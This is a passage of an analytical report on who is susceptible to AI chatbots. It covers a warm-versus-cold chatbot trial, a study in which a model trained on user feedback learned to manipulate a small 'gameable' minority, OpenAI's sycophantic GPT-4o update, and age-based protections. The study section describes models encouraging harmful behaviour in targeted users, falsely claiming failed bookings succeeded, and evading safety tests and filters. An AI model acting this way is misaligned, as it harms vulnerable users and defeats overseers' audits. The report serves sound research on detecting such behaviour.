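Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant. The liking trend used the ratings made after each session of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. The wanting trend used the weekly ratings of separation distress. They sorted people into four profiles by whether each trend rose or fell.

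| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | rises | rises | 45.2% |
| Aligned disengagement | falls | falls | 18.1% |
| Decoupled satiation | rises | falls | 13.8% |
| Decoupled dependency | falls | rises | 23.0% |

These ratings don't justify the label "dependency". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which found that the evidence did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues also note that most addictions tend to get stronger with a higher dose, whereas the warmest version of their chatbot put people off.

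The classification also does not account for the size of a change. A woman whose liking falls from 90 to 88 over the month while her sadness rises from 5 to 8 has the dependency profile, and so does one whose liking falls from 90 to 40 while her sadness rises from 5 to 80.

### How many people noise would put in each profile

A participant's wanting trend is estimated from four weekly answers to one question. Suppose passing influences, such as a bad day at work, make a participant's weekly rating vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The four weeks lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 weeks from the midpoint of the month, and the squares of these distances add up to 5. The standard error of the trend is therefore 10/√5, or about 4.5 points a week, more than twice the average trend of 1.9. Even if every participant's true trend equaled the average, about one in three would appear to want the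 chatbot less over time.

The liking trend is more precise because it draws on about 20 sessions. But its average across all participants was close to zero, because liking rose with the cold versions and fell about as much with the warm ones. Small errors can therefore easily change the trend's direction.

The table compares the published shares with three calculations. The first assumes that nobody's liking or wanting really changed. The second assumes that everyone has a flat liking trend and a wanting trend of 1.9 points a week, and that weekly ratings vary by 10 points, as above. The third uses the published shares of rising and falling trends but assumes that a person's liking trend is unrelated to their wanting trend.

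| Profile | Published | No real change | Same trends for everyone | Liking and wanting unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | 45% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Aligned disengagement | 18% | 25% | 17% | 13% |
| Decoupled satiation | 14% | 25% | 17% | 19% |
| Decoupled dependency | 23% | 25% | 33% | 28% |

All three calculations predict a larger share of people with the dependency profile than the 23% observed in the trial. In the third, 41% of liking trends fall and 68% of wanting trends rise, so 0.41 × 0.68, or 28%, of people would show both by coincidence. The observed share is lower because people who came to like the chatbot more also tended to want it more. The 23% is therefore not evidence of a distinct group in whom wanting no longer follows liking.

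The researchers used a model that pulls noisy personal trends towards the average, as the studies of Dutch adolescents did, whereas the first two calculations treat each person's trend as if it had been estimated separately. After this adjustment, 32% of the trends in wanting were still downward, although the average rose, so the estimated differences between people must have been substantial.

Partial pooling can also change a person's profile. Suppose half of the variation in the four-answer trends is real, so the model gives equal weight to a person's own trend and the average trend of +1.9. A man whose sadness fell by 1 point a week would get a trend of (−1 + 1.9)/2, or about +0.45, and would count as wanting the chatbot more. The model would get the direction of the wanting trend wrong for nearly one person in four. If 80% of the variation in liking trends is also real, it would get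 the direction of the liking trend wrong for about one in seven, and would put about a third of participants in the wrong profile.

Most of the average rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. If distress had stayed level for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points, a straight line through the four ratings would have the same slope of 1.9 points a week. Many people with rising trends may therefore have been reacting to the end of the study, as people often do at the end of a holiday or a course, rather than wanting the chatbot more each week.

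Daily ratings of wanting would help with both problems. Twenty ratings would cut the standard error of each trend by more than half and show whether wanting grew steadily or only at the end.

### One more person in every 23

Noise makes individual labels unreliable, but it affects users of the warm and cold versions alike, so it does not by itself create a difference between the two groups. The comparison between these randomly assigned groups is therefore better evidence than the 23% figure.

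Kirk and colleagues express this comparison as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed for one additional person to have the bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the share of exposed people who had the outcome, and p₀ is the share of unexposed people who had it. For the warm versions compared with the cold ones, the number was 23, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of people who used the warm versions had the dependency profile, compared with 21% of those who used the cold ones.

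The number was also 23 for emotional topics compared with policy. It was 11 for people with a warm version and emotional topics compared with people with a cold version and policy. That corresponds to a difference of about 9 points, roughly the sum of the two separate differences, so the figures give little reason to think that a warm manner is especially risky when the conversation is emotional.

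The difference between the warm and cold versions is uncertain. The researchers tested only whether the warm versions increased the dependency profile (one-sided p = 0.025). The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0 to 9 percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 11 or so high that the effect is negligible. An earlier version of the paper gave numbers needed to harm of 20, 28 and 12 for the three comparisons, which differ little from the current figures relative to this uncertainty.

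The earlier version also found that the gap between people's wanting and liking trends was larger in the companionship conditions by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations, with very small p-values. This comparison is stronger evidence that relationship-seeking and emotional conversations affect the two trends, because it uses the size of each change as well as its direction. But it still compares averages, which could hide large changes in a few people.

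Even the number needed to harm could arise without anyone being unusually susceptible. Suppose that 1,000 people have rising wanting trends, and that with a cold chatbot their liking trends would be spread evenly between −1 and +1 points per session. If a warm chatbot lowered every liking trend by 0.1, the 50 people with trends between 0 and 0.1 would move into the dependency profile. All 1,000 people would be equally susceptible, and those 50 would differ from the rest only because their liking trends would be just above zero with a cold chatbot.

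### How many people the warm versions moved

The "one in 23" figure is a net change, the share of people the warm versions moved into the dependency profile minus the share they moved out of it. If the warm versions moved anyone out, then more than one person in 23 moved in.

If having the dependency profile counts as the bad outcome, Kallus's bounds on the fraction negatively affected limit the share of people whom the warm versions could have moved into the profile. Let p₁ be the share who have the profile with a warm version and p₀ the share who have it with a cold one. The share moved into the profile is at least max(0, p₁ − p₀), which is the net increase if there is one. It could be as high as min(p₁, 1 − p₀), because everyone moved must have the profile with a warm version and lack it with a cold one.

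With rates of 21% and 25%, the share is between 4% and 25%. The table shows three ways 1,000 people could produce these rates.

| | Profile with either version | Only with a warm version | Only with a cold version | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves out | 210 | 40 | 0 | 750 |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 52 | 198 | 158 | 592 |
| As many as possible move | 0 | 250 | 210 | 540 |

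In every row, 250 people have the profile with a warm version and 210 have it with a cold one. A trial that gives each person one version would produce the same results in all three cases, apart from chance, even though the warm versions move 40 people into the profile in the first row and 250 in the last. For the comparison that combines a warm version with emotional topics, the lower limit rises to about 9%.

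The first row is correct if the warm versions never move anyone out of the profile, an assumption called *monotonicity*. Under that assumption, "one in 23" would be the share of people affected. The trial gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because the warmest version put some people off. A man who gradually came to miss a cold but useful chatbot might have found a chatty one irritating from the start and been glad to lose it.

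The middle row shows what would happen if people's profiles depended entirely on passing moods. Their outcomes with the two versions would be unrelated. About 20% of people would have the profile only with a warm version, but this would not be evidence of their susceptibility, because many of them would also have changed profile if they had repeated the month with the same version. A large share of movers would therefore not show that the warm versions had a lasting effect on many people.

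### Narrowing the range with what researchers know about people

As with the website's young and old users, researchers can narrow the range by calculating the limits separately for groups with different characteristics and averaging them. The lower limit rises if the warm versions make the profile more common in some groups and less common in others. Suppose half the participants live alone and half live with others. Among those who live alone, the rate is 20% with a cold version and 35% with a warm one. Among the others, it is 22% with a cold version and 15% with a warm one. The overall rates are still 21% and 25%, but the 15-point increase among people who live alone means that the warm versions moved at least 7.5% of all participants into the profile, nearly twice the original lower limit. The upper limit stays at 25%.

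To lower the upper limit, researchers need a characteristic that identifies people who would usually have the profile with any version. Suppose a fifth of participants lose interest in almost everything they try but hate to give it up, and 85% of them have the profile with either version. Among everyone else, 5% have it with a cold version and 10% with a warm one. The overall rates are again 21% and 25%. In the first group, a warm version could have given the profile only to the 15% who don't have it with a cold one. In the second, it could have done so for at most 10%. The new upper limit is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 10%, or 11%, so the range shrinks from 4–25% to 4–11%.

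Grouping people by an ordinary characteristic would not lower the upper limit. As long as the two rates in every group add up to less than 100%, each group's limit is its rate with a warm version, and these rates average out to the original 25%. To lower the limit for a profile that fewer than a quarter of people have, researchers would need to find a group in which it is very common. Age alone is unlikely to identify such a group.

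Kirk and colleagues recorded many participant characteristics that could be used in such a calculation. Before the trial, participants reported their age, health, use of AI and views on how human-like it should be. Based on the answers about AI, an algorithm classed 56% of people in the two studies as "enthusiasts" for relationship-seeking AI and 44% as "sceptics". If a warm manner increased the dependency profile among enthusiasts and reduced it among sceptics, the lower limit would rise.

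Kallus reanalysed a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they had a job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised employment on average, and without further information the lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero. When Kallus included characteristics recorded before the experiment, the lower limit became positive, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people must therefore have missed out on a job they would have found without the switch. But the characteristics predicted employment only weakly, so the range of possible values for the share harmed narrowed only a little.

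A larger trial could show whether the difference between 21% and 25% is real. But no trial of this kind, whatever its size, would show which row of the table is correct, because all three rows predict the same rates. The range would narrow to a single value only if recorded traits perfectly predicted everyone's profile with at least one of the versions, which is unlikely for feelings about a chatbot.

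Giving each person a warm version for one month and a cold one for another would create order effects, because someone who became attached to the warm chatbot in the first month might miss it in the second. Some people would also change profile by chance.

Even where the limits prove that the warm versions moved some people into the profile, they do not show which people. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average outcome gets worse and comparing their characteristics with those of the whole population. In the invented example, this would point to people who live alone. But 20% of that group would have the profile even with a cold version, and at least 65% would not have it with a warm one, so the warm versions would have moved only a minority of the group.

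## A chatbot trained on user approval that singles out susceptible users

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval, the training determines how the chatbot behaves and can produce different behaviour with different users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small language model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. When only 2% of those users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them and to advise everyone else properly.

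### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies usually adjust their language models with ratings from paid workers. Ratings from users are free, and a chatbot that pleases its users may keep more of them. To study what such training can do, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already gone through safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The model replies to a batch of simulated users, whose opening messages Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance.
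2. Another language model plays the user and rates each conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. They update the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising, and did this in four settings.

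| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket or a room, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
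| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

A user is *gameable* if harmful replies can get them to give positive feedback. At first, all the users were gameable, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Assuming that every user is gameable is fairly realistic for booking, because no user can see that the tool has failed. It is much less realistic for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to keep gambling.

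A user can be gameable without being susceptible. A man who already wants to gamble and rewards a chatbot for agreeing with him is gameable even if the reply doesn't change him. Conversations in the therapy setting end after a single reply, and the researchers did not measure whether that reply changed what the user wanted. Williams and colleagues call the model's behaviour "feedback gaming" and avoid the older term "feedback tampering", which they think fits deeper influence better, such as changing someone's preferences. The advice setting comes closer to measuring susceptibility, because the model's replies made simulated users more likely to act.

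### Two kinds of therapy user

For the main experiment, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into gameable and non-gameable groups. Before replying, the chatbot received notes on each user's age, job, history, character traits and other details. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The language model that played the users also received different instructions for each group. If the problem was overspending, for example, it was told to play a gameable user as wanting the chatbot to approve of it.

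Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and behaved appropriately with the rest. To illustrate this, the researchers wrote two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and paired each with the same message asking for help with his anger. In one profile, Mateo was open to feedback, and the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his stress. In the other, he believed the chatbot was never wrong, and the model told him that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

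### Why training favours different answers

Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating is 2.14 for encouragement and 7.92 for sound advice.

| What the model does | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
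| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The rating is highest when the model answers each kind of user differently. This meets Shchetkina and Berman's condition for personalised messages to be worthwhile, which is that the best message differs between people. The model must also be able to tell the two kinds of user apart, and the notes let it do so.

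The average gain from targeting is only 0.10 points, but a small group can influence training much more than this suggests. Suppose the model starts by giving everyone sound advice, and the researchers take the lowest-rated sixteenth of all conversations, pooled across users, as negative examples. The gameable users' ratings of 4 would all fall into that sixteenth. These users are only 2% of the total but would supply nearly a third of the negative examples (2/6.25). If the model then happened to encourage one of them, the rating of 9 would put that reply among the positive examples.

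A model trained with paid raters usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can't give one rater encouragement and another sound advice. In the example, it would do best to give everyone sound advice, because the 98% would outweigh the 2%. However, Williams and colleagues note that raters who hold conversations with the model themselves may reveal which answers they like.

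Paid raters can still miss errors that nearly everyone would miss. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Paid raters therefore make it harder for a model to target individuals, but do not prevent deception that works on most people.

### Why averages and standard tests miss it

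A company that tracked only average approval would see a small improvement, from 7.92 to 8.02 in the example. Standard safety tests would not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether the model praises a poem or argument more when, for example, the user says they like it. The toxicity test measures the share of sentences that the model completes offensively at least once in 25 attempts. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

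| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy training, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy training, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original, if anything slightly better. The test questions contain no notes about a gullible user, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked a trained model, without any notes, whether to try methamphetamine for the first time, it advised against it. When they added two lines saying that the user was overly dependent on the chatbot and treated its words as absolute truth, it recommended the drug. A company would miss this behaviour no matter how many test questions it asked, if none of them contained hints that the user was susceptible.

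Reading real conversations works better, but a small sample can miss the gameable users. If 2% of conversations involve them, a random audit of 100 conversations has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of those conversations. Audits that include some will have only about two on average, and the auditor might take them for isolated mistakes. The auditor would need to read 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one, or 2,995 if only one conversation in 1,000 involved a gameable user.

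An auditor could also test the model on pairs of users who differ in one trait, as Williams and colleagues did with Mateo. A large difference between the two answers would reveal the targeting, even if the auditor hadn't found a real gameable user. But the auditor would have to guess which trait matters.

### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the test scores, with toxicity falling to 0.04, so a company could easily have believed it had worked.

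The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. When one user wondered whether reading subtitles all weekend at a film festival would be tiring, the model agreed and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that its search had failed. The filter often missed this kind of steering, even though its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

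### Finding gameable users without obvious hints

Telling a model that a user is gullible is almost telling it that the user is gameable, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with less direct hints. This time, half of the users were gameable.

In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The notes might mention a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullible traits. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. A model can therefore target users by a trait unrelated to vulnerability, which is much harder for an auditor to guess.

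In another version, the model received no notes, and the two kinds of user differed only subtly in their opening messages. The model struggled to distinguish them after one message but had no trouble after a second. Finally, the researchers gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only from the later conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

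These results show that a model can learn from indirect hints, but they don't show that it would do so when only 2% of users are gameable. With the invented ratings above, encouragement earns a higher expected rating only if the user has more than a 6/11 (about 55%) chance of being gameable. When half of all users are gameable, a hint that is slightly more common among them is enough. When 2% are gameable, the hint must be about 59 times as common among them as among everyone else. Explicit notes about gullibility easily meet this requirement, but a single remark in a conversation probably would not.

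A model that kept the 75% and 20% rates in a population with 2% gameable users would behave harmfully in about 21% of conversations, mostly with users who disliked the behavior. An audit would easily find this, and the low ratings would push the model to stop. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the share of gameable users.

But several weak hints can add up to a strong one. If six independent hints were each twice as common among gameable users as among other users, all six would appear together 64 times as often among gameable users. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation could have many more than six hints about each user.

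### Simulated users and small models

The experiment used language models in place of real users, and the researchers instructed these models to reward harmful replies. The simulation therefore can't show how many real users are gameable or how strongly they would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that targeting can emerge, not how often it does, and that their argument requires only a small minority of users to be gameable. They did not repeat the experiment with real people because it would have been expensive and might have been unethical.

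This is a good answer to the objection that most people don't behave like the simulated users, but a weaker one to doubts about the strength of the feedback signal. A language model rated every conversation and always followed its instructions, whereas a real user may give no feedback for weeks and then press thumbs up for an unrelated reason. If gameable users gave feedback rarely or inconsistently, the chatbot might not learn to treat them differently.

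Another possible objection is that Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024. Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour increased in three Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. But they report the 2% result only for Llama-3-8B, and today's leading models are far more capable than any of these. A more capable model could recognise gameable users from fainter hints, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. The experiment does not show which difference would matter more.

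Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, particularly methods that reward a model for the results of long conversations. Their attempts to train on conversations of up to ten steps were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two steps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after the simulation, ChatGPT's users saw a milder version of the same problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company started to withdraw the update three days later.

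The GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". These are the company's own judgements, and it did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

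The updated model did well in offline tests before release, although none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update, and on average they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics are good.

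The episode supports one part of Williams and colleagues' argument, that training on approval can make a widely used chatbot too agreeable while average measures improve. It provides no evidence that the chatbot singled out susceptible users. OpenAI says that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it has no evidence that they do so broadly, and it does not compare different kinds of user.

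The speed of the withdrawal is not very reassuring either. The company recognised the problem within two days of the full release, when the new behaviour was reaching ordinary users worldwide. If the update had changed the answers only for a gameable 2% of users, far fewer people would have noticed, and most of those affected would have been giving it a thumbs up.

### Training on real users' reactions

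*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot using reactions from real users. People can add a heart to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of Llama-3-70B. They randomly assigned users to a version trained with no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight on hearts.

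Placing a moderate weight on hearts increased their rate by 9.7%, and a high weight increased it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The replies became more cheerful, and too much weight on hearts could lead the model to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. If the version with no weight on hearts received them at that rate, a 28% increase would mean about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The average does not show whether the three extra hearts came from many users or a few.

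Users who react often also have more influence on the training. If 2% of users gave hearts ten times as often as everyone else, they would provide 17% of all hearts. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including personal writing and bonding with the chatbot. The people whose approval most shapes the model may therefore be unusually attached to it, although a heart doesn't show that someone is gameable.

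Another team training a public chatbot decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, and often gave none when the chatbot asked a useful question. The balance of positive and negative feedback also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. A model trained to predict approval could therefore predict it accurately by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply. After an unsuccessful experiment, the team used these predictions only as additional scores for ranking possible replies.

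*CharacterFlywheel* does not report whether the reply that earned the most approval also differed between users, as targeting would require.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on manipulation with real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments cover public policy, finance and health, and measure both how often models use manipulative tactics and how people's beliefs and behaviour change. The results could help to replace the simulated users' reactions with real ones. But the experiments test existing models, so they do not show whether training on approval would teach a model whom to manipulate.

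Without exposing anyone to harmful advice, a company could test whether training on user feedback leads a chatbot to single out susceptible users. It could train one version of a model with user feedback and another without it, then give both versions the same invented users, some with traits found among people who often reward agreement. If only the version trained on feedback answered those users differently from the others, the feedback would be the likely cause. To choose realistic traits, the company would first have to study which of its real users reward bad advice.

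## Protecting the people who are most easily shifted

Protecting susceptible people selectively means identifying them, and the same information would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. A company that learns which users reward bad advice, for example, could give them more careful answers or try to sell them more. It can avoid singling out individuals by protecting a whole category of people, such as everyone under 18, but this leaves out susceptible people who don't belong to the category. Protecting all users would include them, but it would also burden many people who don't need protection.

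### How often a detector is right

If a company could accurately predict who is at risk, it could leave most users alone, offer help suited to each person, and withdraw that help when a crisis had passed. But the people a company most wants to find are often rare, and when they are, most of the people flagged by even a good detector will not be at risk.

OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people with these signs (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its *specificity*). Among a million users, 1,500 have the signs, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flags are correct.

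The same detector does much better when the condition is more common.

| Share of users with the condition | Correct flags per million users | False flags per million users | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

For a rare condition, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the detector caught every real case, the share of correct flags in the top row would rise only from 12% to 13%. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the share would rise to 57%.

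Repeated screening adds more false alarms. If each ordinary user had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged each week, 41% of them would be flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each of them more often. Screening only once would not solve the problem, because susceptibility can change. Among the Dutch adolescents, slopes for happiness in one period barely predicted those seven months later.

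A company could check each flag with a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, 92% of the people flagged twice would be real cases, although the two tests together would miss 19% of real cases. But if one language model wrongly flags a novelist because of the dialogue they write, another may well make the same mistake. A human reviewer would be a more independent check, but a stranger would then be reading private conversations.

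Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. There are 7.4 false flags for every correct one, so acting on the flags is worthwhile only if the benefit of helping one real case is more than 7.4 times the harm of acting on one false alarm. Showing a helpline number easily meets this condition, but telling a parent or restricting an adult's account may not.

A detector that is too inaccurate to justify intrusive protection can still be accurate enough for a seller to exploit people profitably. For example, an offer might cost $1 per person to make and bring in $50 from each person who is strongly attached to a chatbot, but nothing from anyone else. If the seller made the offer to all users, it would bring in an average of 7.5 cents per person and lose money. If the seller made it only to the people the detector flagged, it would bring in about $6 per person.

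Even a correctly flagged user may not be susceptible to influence, because the flag only identifies a sign. *The High-benefit Approach*, an article on precision medicine, notes that the patients at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit from treatment. The same could be true of chatbot users. Suppose a third of one group will be depressed next month whichever chatbot they use, while in another group a flattering chatbot raises the rate from 5% to 15%. A company that ranked people by their risk of depression would protect the first group, even though only the second would benefit.

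### Rose's two strategies

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) compares two ways of preventing disease. A *high-risk strategy* looks for susceptible individuals and protects them. A *population strategy* tries to reduce whatever makes the disease common in the whole population.

Rose saw several advantages in the high-risk strategy. The advice suits the person who receives it, and both doctor and patient have a reason to take it seriously. The strategy also concentrates limited resources on the people who stand to gain the most, and spares everyone else any side effects. He mainly doubted how much disease it could prevent. In data he cited on Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 and over had by far the highest risk, but they accounted for 1% of births and only 13% of cases. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 but accounted for half the cases, because there were so many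 of them.

The share of cases that comes from a high-risk group depends on the group's size and how much higher its risk is. If 2% of users have 20 times the risk of everyone else, they account for 29% of cases, so even if they were perfectly protected, the other 71% would still occur. If they have 100 times the risk, they account for 67%. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a comparison of smoking policies, similarly concludes that targeting the high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases arise in it. For chatbots, nobody knows how much of the harm falls on such a group, because OpenAI and Anthropic count signs of trouble rather than the effects of the chatbot.

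Rose also warned that when everyone in a population has the same exposure, comparisons within it can find only markers of susceptibility. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if every popular chatbot flattered its users, a study comparing those users might find that loneliness predicted dependence but miss that flattery contributed to it. The researchers would need to compare different chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues did when they randomised how warm a chatbot was.

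A population strategy does not require anyone to detect or list vulnerable people. If a company can remove a cause of harm from its product, Rose's argument implies that susceptibility to that cause "ceases to matter". The drawback is what he called the *prevention paradox*, in which a measure that brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person in it. Most people would not have been harmed anyway, so they have little reason to welcome the measure. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes how money and political attention therefore tend to go to measures aimed at individuals.

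Protecting easily shifted people can make chatbots substantially worse for other users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warm versions of the chatbot more likeable and engaging than the cold ones, though about equally helpful. Making every chatbot cold would take away something that many adults enjoy without harm.

A rough calculation shows when that sacrifice is worthwhile. Suppose a feature benefits each of 98 users by 1 unit and harms each of the other two by 100 units. Removing it for everyone prevents 200 units of harm and gives up 98 units of benefit, a net gain of 102. Removing it only for users flagged by a detector with 99% specificity gains 200 units times the detector's sensitivity, minus about 1 unit for users flagged by mistake. Targeting is therefore better only if the detector finds more than about 51% of the susceptible users. Counting the loss of privacy from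 monitoring everyone would raise this threshold.

Rose thought that removing an unusual exposure could be presumed safe, but that supporters of a new protective measure should have to prove it safe. On that view, a company needs less evidence to stop a chatbot from claiming to have feelings than to start scanning conversations for signs of attachment.

### Protecting people by age

Age limits lie between the two strategies. They are easy to explain and give every child the same protection, without anyone having to judge a particular child's mental state. Minors are also much more common than people in a crisis, so with an equally accurate detector, a smaller share of the people flagged would be flagged by mistake.

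Inferring susceptibility from age produces the same kind of error. If minors are a tenth of users and one in five of them is susceptible to some feature, only about 18% of the users flagged in the table's last row are susceptible, even though 91% of them are minors. An age limit also doesn't protect susceptible adults. A 17-year-old who is strongly attached to a chatbot would lose the protection when she turned 18, even though nothing else about her had changed.

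A company has to know its users' ages to apply an age limit. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) that ChatGPT would predict whether an account probably belonged to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the prediction can change over time, and an adult's account may move to the teenage version after years of ordinary use. The adult can undo this by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company.

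ChatGPT for Teens launched on 19 August 2026. Koh (2026) reports in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that it is meant to filter out harmful content, such as material promoting self-harm, violence or eating disorders. But Koh argues that governments should make age checks compulsory.

Judging such a system requires knowing what share of minors it treats as adults and what share of adults it treats as minors. Suppose a tenth of accounts belong to minors, and the system misses 10% of them and misclassifies 5% of adults. Among 1,000 accounts, it would correctly restrict 90 minors, miss 10, and wrongly restrict 45 adults. A third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults, each of whom would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age. The company could restrict fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is young, but it would then miss more minors.

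404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as calling possible identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" that the company considered worthwhile.

Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, went further. After several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In the meantime, it limited those chats to two hours a day and introduced its own age checks. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* describes the replacement, interactive stories in which teenagers choose what happens next but cannot chat freely. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also lists the ban in its guide to the service.

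Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban, but that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages. The ban's benefit also depends on what teenagers do instead. A boy who used to talk with a character for two hours each evening might see his friends, or he might move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

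In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans. She worries that bans would cut children off from useful tools, and instead recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls can allow for differences between children of the same age. They work less well for children whose parents are inattentive or are themselves the problem, and these children may need protection most.

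### The average and the vulnerable consumer in European law

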